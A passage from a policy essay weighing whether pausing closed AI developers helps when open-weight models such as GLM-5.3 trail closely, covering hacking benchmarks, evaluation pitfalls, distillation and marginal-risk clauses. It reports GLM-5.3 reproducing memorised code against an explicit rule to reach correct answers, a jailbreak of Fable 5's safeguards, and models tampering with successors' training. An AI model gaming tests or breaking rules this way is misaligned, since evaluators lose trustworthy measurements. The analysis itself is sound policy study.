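| Japan's AI Safety Institute, one attempt per task | 52% | 21% | Opus 4.8: 33% |
| Z.ai | 54% | | Mythos 5: 78% |
| CAISI, best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 | about 61% | 21% | Opus 4.8: 38%, GPT-5.5: 41%, Mythos Preview: 57% |

The scores for GLM-5.3 agree well, considering that CAISI kept the best of three attempts. CAISI's figures for the other models come from its July report, which mentions no such selection, so it is risky to conclude from the last row that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos Preview.

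How often each model completes an attack is a better comparison than its average score. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels, where an attacker controls what the program does next, on 8 of the 41 tasks. Opus 4.8 reached it once and GLM-5.2 never did. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview reached that level on almost half of the tasks in the version of the test without hints. Yet *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, in The Decoder, gives its average score in fully autonomous mode as 9.55 out of 16, only slightly above GLM-5.3's 8.34 in the Japanese test. GLM-5.3 often completes most of the steps to a working attack but not all of them, and a partial attack is much less useful to an attacker than its score suggests.

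GLM-5.3 is further behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. A news report by Baptista and Chen gives Z.ai's results from a timed test of attack development. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, still fewer than the 181 that Mythos 5 completed in two hours. Mythos 5 completed 247 in six.

The AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 scenarios, drawn from real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once each, moving from a compromised application into internal services, working across several machines, and writing and repairing its own tools to extract the target data. This was the best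 result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Every evaluator had some interest in the result. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It had also warned that Mythos Preview's ability would spread, and finding that a freely available model can match it supports that warning. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China over AI. Irregular sells AI security, so alarming results may bring it customers. Z.ai benefits from looking capable, which makes its admission that GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 more believable. The Japanese institute has no model to sell, and its score is close to Z.ai's. Because these interests differ, the shared finding of a large jump over GLM-5.2 is hard to dismiss as marketing or politics.

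Evaluators found that the model's safeguards gave little protection against misuse, so its measured ability is close to what an attacker gets.

If the threshold is the ability to build working attacks on widely used software from known flaws, GLM-5.3 has clearly reached it. If the threshold is the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April, GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability but succeeds less often. These tests don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into well-defended systems without human help, because they included no comparable systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook GLM-5.3 on general ability in November, needs the same tests.

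### How the test goes wrong

**Weak elicitation** means failing to get a model to show what it can do. In the first Japanese run of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. Those scores made the new model look much worse at hacking than its predecessor.

The institute's staff then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then reran the tests. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. They could not tell which setting mattered most.

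An evaluator who had stopped after the first run could have told a regulator that the public models were safely behind. When a score is surprisingly low, evaluators should check the test for faults, especially since attackers can keep adjusting their setup until something works. The Japanese institute likewise says that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not establish that an open-weight model lacks it.

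**Cheating by the model** usually inflates its score. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what has changed. The rules of that test allowed this. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model's weights.

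Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation probably distorts the comparison between open and closed models less than it distorts the scores themselves. It matters more if the threshold concerns discovering unknown flaws, because memorised code can then make a model look more dangerous than it is. An attacker targeting unpatched machines can use a memorised exploit just as well as one the model worked out.

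**Proxies that stop short of real harm** are hard to avoid, because nobody can let a model attack a real hospital. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, whereas in a real browser an attacker who takes control of V8 still has to escape the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The flaws it tests are also already public, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can find new ones.

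Tests of flaw-finding have a similar problem. In CyberGym, a model has to review code, identify flaws and confirm that they are real. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 raw crashes, and manual checking confirmed only 9 of them as previously unknown flaws. A crash only suggests a possible flaw, so someone still has to check it.

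Testing a model on its own can make it look less dangerous than it is, because the test doesn't measure what the model could do with a skilled person correcting its mistakes.

**Treating one good score as proof of equivalence** is probably the mistake most likely to mislead a board, because the score itself can be accurate. On July 1, Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, announced that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". A week later, CAISI published its ExploitBench scores, with GLM-5.2 far behind Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Mythos Preview scored 66%. GLM-5.2 may well have roughly matched Mythos at finding bugs in the tests Sivesind describes, but it was much worse at exploiting them.

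Readers could make the same mistake with GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 24 points below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

Two models can also score nearly the same because the test is too easy. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Harder tests such as ExploitBench later revealed it. Before accepting that two models are equivalent, a board should check whether any model scores much higher on the same test. If none does, the test may not be able to distinguish them.

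### Biological ability

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and most of it consists of answers to written questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check the answers.

Two general science tests compared open-weight and closed models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 91% and 90%, while the closed models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored 91% and 93%. These scores are too close to distinguish the models. On FrontierScience, which used science olympiad problems, the two open-weight models scored 74% to 75%, Opus 4.8 about 80% and Mythos Preview 83%. The open-weight models evidently know a great deal of science,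 but making a pathogen also depends on practical laboratory skill, which neither test measures.

OpenAI's classification of its own models gives a rough idea of where GLM-5.2 stands. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. GLM-5.2 roughly matches the general ability of GPT-5.2, which came out five months later. It would be surprising if GLM-5.2, with a browser and some tuning, were worse at biology than ChatGPT Agent.

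A developer could in principle have prevented this by leaving biology out of the training data, but removing only part of it may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

Open-weight models have therefore probably reached the level at which OpenAI started treating its own models as High. This is an inference from general ability, and OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High does not show that the model helps novices. Uplift trials with the open-weight models would be much better evidence.

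Even extensive testing may not establish whether a model has reached the threshold. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

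A pause threshold has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A pause that requires proof that a model is dangerous may start too late, while one that starts whenever nobody can rule out the danger may force developers to pause often. The same standard should apply to closed and open-weight models. A company that pauses because it can't rule out a danger in its own model should not call the public models safe merely because nobody has proved them dangerous. A company that wants to release a model because "the public already has this" should have to show that the public model can do the dangerous task.

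## Estimating what pausing closed developers still achieves

Pausing closed developers could still help if the tests show that a closed model has crossed a threshold and an open-weight model has too, or soon will. A pause might reduce misuse at the threshold level, keep all developers from reaching much higher capability levels, stop the leading companies from handing their research over to a dangerous model, and give defenders time to prepare. Some of these benefits disappear when open-weight models are close in capability, but others hardly change.

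### Which gains survive

Of the gains from a pause, reduced misuse is the easiest to lose. It lasts only until an equivalent open-weight model is released, so if one is already public, the pause does not reduce misuse. Even before then, the pause prevents only the misuse that would have got past the safeguards developers normally put on closed models.

A pause can more easily keep people from getting abilities far beyond those of today's open-weight models, at least for a while. The companies with the most computing power would probably develop those abilities first, so stopping them delays when the abilities first appear. This requires the companies to stop training stronger models, not just withhold finished ones from customers.

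Keeping a dangerous model out of AI research at the leading companies is about as useful when the public has an equivalent as when it doesn't, because a model that does much of a company's research could tamper with the training of its successors in either case. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

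A pause brings this gain only if it covers internal use. Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company's monitoring can't catch a customer making a bioweapon, nobody should trust it to catch a swarm of agents poisoning the next model's training data.

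That is persuasive about models that their developers can't control. It is less persuasive about misuse, because a model that obeyed everyone perfectly might be too dangerous to sell but still fairly safe for a few trusted staff to use. Patel's rule would also give open-weight developers 90 days to distil from each new model before its own developer could use it for research.

In June, Willison (2026) quoted a related proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else had access to it. Howard said the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. But the second-ranked company could use the model to overtake the first, so the frontier would still move. (Howard doesn't actually want to slow self-improvement. The proposal was aimed at people who say they do.)

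A pause on closed developers still gives defenders time to prepare, if they can use that time. A software company with early access to a closed model can find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have an open-weight equivalent. If the pause also denies defenders access to the model, they spend that time working with older tools.

### What the pause costs

Closed developers' lead over open-weight models provides warning time. Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the lead at about six months. Alexander argues that closed developers would have those six months to warn everyone and prepare if they had learned to control their own models but open-weight models were still dangerous. Even after that, the defenders would have the stronger AI. A six-month halt in closed developers' training could use up the whole lead.

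Sources agree less about what a national lead is worth. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. Amodei warns of grave danger if China leads, but Bauschard finds that he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Even Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

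Estimates of the lead can go out of date quickly. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't all measure hacking, so Amodei may still have been right, but it would be risky for a board to plan on the full twelve months.

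A developer with a seven-month lead can pause for two months and still be well ahead, but the lead adds little safety if the developer refuses to pause for fear of losing it. The commercial cost of pausing may also be lower than companies fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after it announced its six-week pretraining delay and its proposals for legislation.

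The other main harm is to honest users, who lose the closed model and its safeguards at the same time as attackers do. The programmer antirez argues that this already happens in software security, where open-source maintainers outside the special access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can get hold of frontier models or train open-weight ones further. This is a better argument for letting defenders keep access during a pause than for not pausing. But an exception for a few large companies would leave out many of the people who maintain widely used software.

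### A toy calculation

A calculation with invented inputs shows how the lag limits what a pause can do. Let L be the number of months between the day a closed model would have come out and the day its open-weight equivalent comes out. Let P be the length, in months, of a pause that begins on the first of those days and stops closed developers from both releasing and training models.

Without the pause, the public gets the dangerous ability at month 0. With it, the public gets the ability when the pause ends or when the open-weight model arrives, whichever comes first:

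delay in public access = min(L, P).

Meanwhile, open-weight developers gain P months on the closed ones:

remaining closed lead = max(0, L − P).

For a six-month pause, this gives:

| Lag L (months) | Delay in public access (months) | Closed lead after the pause (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |

A lag of zero means the public already has the ability. Most recent estimates of the lag are between 4 and 7 months, and the longest estimate from the private benchmarks is 10 months.

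The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The closed model is finished when the pause begins, and its developer would have released it that day.
- Every closed developer near the threshold pauses for the same six months. If one rival released an equivalent after a month, the delay would be one month.
- Releasing the closed model would have given attackers the dangerous ability, so its safeguards count for nothing.
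- The open-weight model can do the dangerous task as well as the closed one, and attackers can afford to run it.
- Closed developers make no progress during the pause and continue at their old speed afterwards.
- Open-weight developers keep publishing and keep their usual pace.

With a lag of four months, the last two months of the pause add nothing to the delay. They may also do harm, because if open-weight developers can go beyond the level of the paused models, they will be two months ahead by the end of the pause. The zero in the table does not include this lead.

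The assumption about safeguards makes the pause look more effective than it is. If the closed model's safeguards worked perfectly, attackers would have to wait for the open-weight model with or without a pause, so the delay would be zero in every row of the table. The closed developers would still lose up to six months of their lead. Real safeguards stop some misuse, so the delays shown are upper limits. Withholding a model achieves less when its safeguards are strong.

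Much the same arithmetic applies to more capable models. Suppose a model well above the threshold takes another twelve months of work. Without a pause, a closed developer builds it by month 12. With a six-month pause and a four-month lag, an open-weight developer builds it by month 16 and a closed developer by month 18. The pause delays the first such model by four months, but anyone can download that model.

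Amodei argues that slowing down by even a year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment work. By this arithmetic, a pause that binds only closed developers can't cause a delay that long, because the delay can't exceed open-weight models' lag behind closed ones unless open-weight developers slow down too.

A pause that stops only releases delays public access by as much as one that also stops training. But the companies continue training, so they keep their lead in the laboratory. They also continue using their strongest models for research, so the pause has none of the benefits of stopping that use.

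### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order took two closed models offline, days before a Chinese developer published the weights of a strong rival model.

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that week, both built on the same model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards against uses such as hacking. Only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, could use Mythos 5, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

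On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all of the model's users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

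The government's letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that the method came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that it turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company obeyed the order but objected that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, and that frontier companies could release almost nothing new if the government recalled every model that had a narrow one.

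Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and that some observers saw the order as punishment. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, called it "cartoonish". Ball also speculated that people worried about AI's existential risks might welcome the order, since it could slow development.

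On June 13, the day after the order, Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on June 16 under the permissive MIT licence. By the next day, nine companies were hosting the model, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Almost all of them charged $4.40 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Opus models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that GLM-5.2 was at the top of the leaderboards for open models within a week.

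Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations on June 26. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

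The episode shows that a government can take a closed model away from its users within hours, which it couldn't have done with GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. But an order can easily cut off the wrong people. The directive named only foreigners, yet Americans lost access too. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to fix software, lost it for at least two weeks.

GLM-5.2, the open model the public could switch to, was not an equivalent replacement. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that on a test of writing business documents, GLM-5.2 had an Elo rating of 1,266 and Fable 5 had 1,587. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means Fable 5 would win about 86% of head-to-head comparisons. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was also far behind Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws.

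The order can't have prompted the development of GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes months, but it may have affected the timing of the release. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that Z.ai began the rollout on a Saturday, which is unusual, and suggests that the company wanted to exploit ill feeling towards Anthropic. Lambert also called the continuing ban "a severe economic dagger", because it gave GLM-5.2 time to win customers from the American companies. Some of those customers would probably have switched anyway because of the price.

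The episode also can't show whether a pause reduces misuse. Nobody has published a count of attacks prevented, and P in the toy calculation was only about 0.6 months. The order was triggered by a jailbreak rather than a newly measured capability, and it restricted access to finished models without forbidding Anthropic to train new ones. The episode is therefore almost no evidence of what a six-month halt in training would do to the closed developers' lead.

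### Whether a pause would slow open-weight developers too

In the toy calculation, open-weight developers progress at their usual pace while closed developers make no progress. But open-weight developers might slow down, because they learn a lot from closed developers by copying their ideas and training on their models' outputs.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far this can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

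Ideas do spread quickly. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from having to work out what succeeds. Leaders copy too, especially from developers who publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

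Distillation helps more. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, which is close to R1's 80%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. This kind of training needs about 4 billion tokens of output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten.

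Epoch AI admits that the evidence behind that guess is thin. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat its rivals with a sixth of the usual training data, but distillation was only part of the method. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to learn to reason across many kinds of task, and distillation alone can't replace it.

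The US government makes a much stronger claim. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. In their advisory, quoted in CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

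The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' allegations that the companies opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that hid the origin of the requests. When a provider blocked one route, the companies allegedly switched automatically to another. Z.ai alone allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

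Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to fine-tune Kimi K3 and train it with reinforcement learning. Fable 5 was available for about three days before the June shutdown, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 fifteen days after Fable 5 returned. Less than three weeks of access may be enough to improve a nearly finished model through distillation, but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from elsewhere.

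The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* takes a middle position that fits this evidence better than the advisory's word "core". It says that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models, and that distillation cheaply closes the last gap between a good model and one near the frontier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks even this advantage may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

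If distillation mostly helps open-weight developers close the last of their gap with closed models, withholding a new closed model should slow them as they approach its level. But they can still train on the outputs of closed models already on sale, so the effect would be weak at first and grow as they caught up with those models. A pause that stopped training but still let the newest model go on sale would give them a better model to distill from.

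Suppose open-weight developers work at half their usual pace (a made-up figure) throughout a six-month pause, with every other assumption unchanged. With a four-month lag, they complete three months' work during the pause and finish the fourth a month after it ends.

| Lag L (months) | Delay at usual pace | Delay at half pace | Closed lead at usual pace | Closed lead at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
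| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The slowdown adds two months of protection from misuse when the lag is four months and none in the other cases. It has a larger effect on the closed lead, extending it by three months when the lag is seven or ten months. If the public already has the ability, the slowdown changes neither.

The real effect over six months is probably smaller than this. Open-weight developers have plenty of existing models to learn from, and a pause would send them customers whose money could pay for more computing power. However, they may not keep publishing their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, public access would come later whether or not closed developers paused.

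### Whether open-weight models are the immediate problem

One argument for concentrating on closed developers, however close the open-weight models are, is the risk of recursive self-improvement. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, considers recursive self-improvement the biggest current danger from AI because it could go on until nobody could contain the result. danielms argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough and can't work for long enough to start the process, and that developers away from the frontier lack the enormous computing power it would take. The models inside leading companies are far ahead at AI research, according to danielms, who thinks the gap is probably widening. danielms therefore proposes stopping frontier development, which doesn't require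 banning open weights.

Much of the argument depends on the point about computing power. AI research takes thinking, which a model can supply, and experiments, which need chips. If one can't easily substitute for the other, a thousand automated researchers with few chips will mostly wait for results. If better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a developer with a modest supply of chips might get much further. Researchers disagree about which is true, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes, but scarce chips would slow a small developer either way.

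The claim about ability will hold for less time. If leading closed models began speeding up AI research over the summer, and open-weight models trail by about half a year, open-weight models could have a similar ability early in 2027. The argument would then depend almost entirely on computing power. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese companies to stay roughly the same or grow over the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making chips, but it is less sure about later years. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, so the controls don't completely prevent Chinese developers from competing.

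For now, danielms is probably right about runaway self-improvement. Pausing training and internal research at the leading companies would address most of that danger, and a published model of similar ability would be a poor reason to continue that work.

Pausing closed developers does less to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a frontier model or a data centre full of chips. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

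Alexander accepts that people will misuse open-weight models but would still wait before restricting them. He argues that governments must act in advance against a hostile superintelligence, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminals are less patient, so they would cause some smaller disaster first, and governments would then overreact, as they usually do. Alexander admits that waiting could fail for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a huge one becomes possible.

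Waiting for a disaster before acting is also much riskier with open-weight models than with closed ones. After the first serious attack, a government could shut down a closed model that evening, as one did with Fable 5. It could ban new open-weight releases just as quickly, but the model used in the attack and comparable ones already published would stay in circulation. The difference in risk is greater in biology than in hacking, where defenders can at least patch the flaws.

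## Applying the marginal-risk argument

A closed developer whose model has crossed a threshold can argue that stopping would achieve little, because anyone can already download a comparable model. That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If B is the set of models and tools that already exist (the baseline) and m is the new model, then

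marginal risk of m = risk with B and m − risk with B alone.

The first term alone is the absolute risk, the total from everything available. A model can add almost nothing to a total that is already alarming, and people disagree about whether its small contribution should count in the developer's favour.

### From open releases to company pauses

The marginal-risk argument entered AI policy through the debate about publishing weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that studies of misuse often showed only what a model could help with. If a search engine finds the same instructions, the model has added little. They asked researchers to establish what attackers could already do without open models, and how well existing defences would cope, before estimating what the models added. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications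 and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, made the same comparison in its report on models with widely available weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting these models and advised the government to keep monitoring the risk.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing Kapoor and colleagues, says it remains unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

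The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of an open release as the extent to which it "counterfactually increases societal risk" beyond that from existing models or other technologies. Estimating this requires a comparison with what would have happened without the release, which cannot be observed. The report therefore warns that such estimates are complex and depend on the context.

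Later in 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published a more detailed version of the argument in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, though they admit that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with that baseline. They call for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring when an open release surpasses the best closed models, but only a simplified evaluation and industry self-governance when it is well below them. Z.ai has an interest in this approach because its own models have trailed the best closed ones.

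Open-weight developers use the marginal-risk argument to defend publication, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025, and closed developers can use it to justify continuing when they would otherwise pause. Each group can cite the other's models, since closed companies already sell access to the capability and anyone can already download it. If regulators accept both claims without scrutiny, neither group will ever have to stop.

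### Rival clauses in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a clause about rivals since April 2025. OpenAI said at the time that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

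Two of those conditions are weaker than they look when the rival has published weights. The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, and the rival's release has already raised the baseline, so OpenAI's adjustment will seem to add less. The other is easy to meet, because almost any filter on a closed service is more protective than safeguards that users can remove. Lowering the safeguard requirement can also remove the reason to pause, even though the clause doesn't mention pauses, because the framework calls for a halt only when safeguards fall short.

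The clause would be hard to invoke for OpenAI's Astra. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model meets the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without human direction. Evaluators have not shown that any open-weight model can do this.

The clause may not last. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed preparing structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

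Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, treats the argument more openly. It describes marginal risk analysis as the argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may rely on this argument even when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. Its published risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve these reports. If a report relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve it.

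Anthropic allows the argument because a lone pause could backfire. If one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

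Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a very capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a model that capable can already make such an argument, and Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

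Neither promise is much use when open-weight models are close behind. Their developers are competitors without durable safeguards, so the second situation doesn't arise. The first depends on the meaning of "soon", which the policy doesn't define. If an open equivalent six months away counts as soon, Anthropic might never qualify as being in the lead. Both promises also apply only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so a dangerous level of hacking or biological ability would not trigger them. (Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well.)

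The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's procedure is the best of these because it requires the company to make the argument in public and takes the final decision away from the chief executive. But it sets no limit on total risk.

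### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the risk of a serious cyberattack is 100 on an invented scale in a world with no capable AI models, 110 with the models now public, and 112 with a new model added. The risk with the new model is then 2 points higher than in today's world and 12 points higher than in a world with no capable models.

The 2-point figure is the right one for a company deciding alone, because the company can't withdraw anyone else's model. The 12-point figure measures how much all these models together have raised the risk, so it is the better guide to how much a government should spend on defences. It would be unfair to blame the newest developer for all 12 points, but that developer would be misleading people if it cited the 2-point figure as evidence that the world was safe.

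A regulator may need a number in between. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points from existing models come from weights people have already downloaded, and 4 come from closed services. The regulator can't reduce the 6, but it can order all the closed services to stop. Pausing the new model alone prevents 2 points of risk, while pausing every closed model prevents those 2 plus the 4 from existing services, for a total of 6.

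That sum is valid only if the models' contributions to risk add up, but they often overlap because an attacker needs only one good model. Suppose two closed developers have equivalent models. Either model alone would raise the risk from 100 to 112, and both together would raise it to 113. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 1 point. But together they have raised it by 13 points, so holding each responsible only for its own marginal point leaves 11 points that neither is responsible for.

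If a government can pause both developers at once, it can prevent all 13 points. A small marginal risk is then a reason to pause both together rather than to exempt either one. But if one of the two models is open-weight and already public, no order can bring the risk below 112, and pausing the developer of the closed model prevents only 1 point.

Anthropic's word "unavoidably" applies, for practical purposes, to the risk from weights that are already public, but to the risk from a rival's closed service only if nobody can persuade or compel the rival to stop.

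### How small additions accumulate

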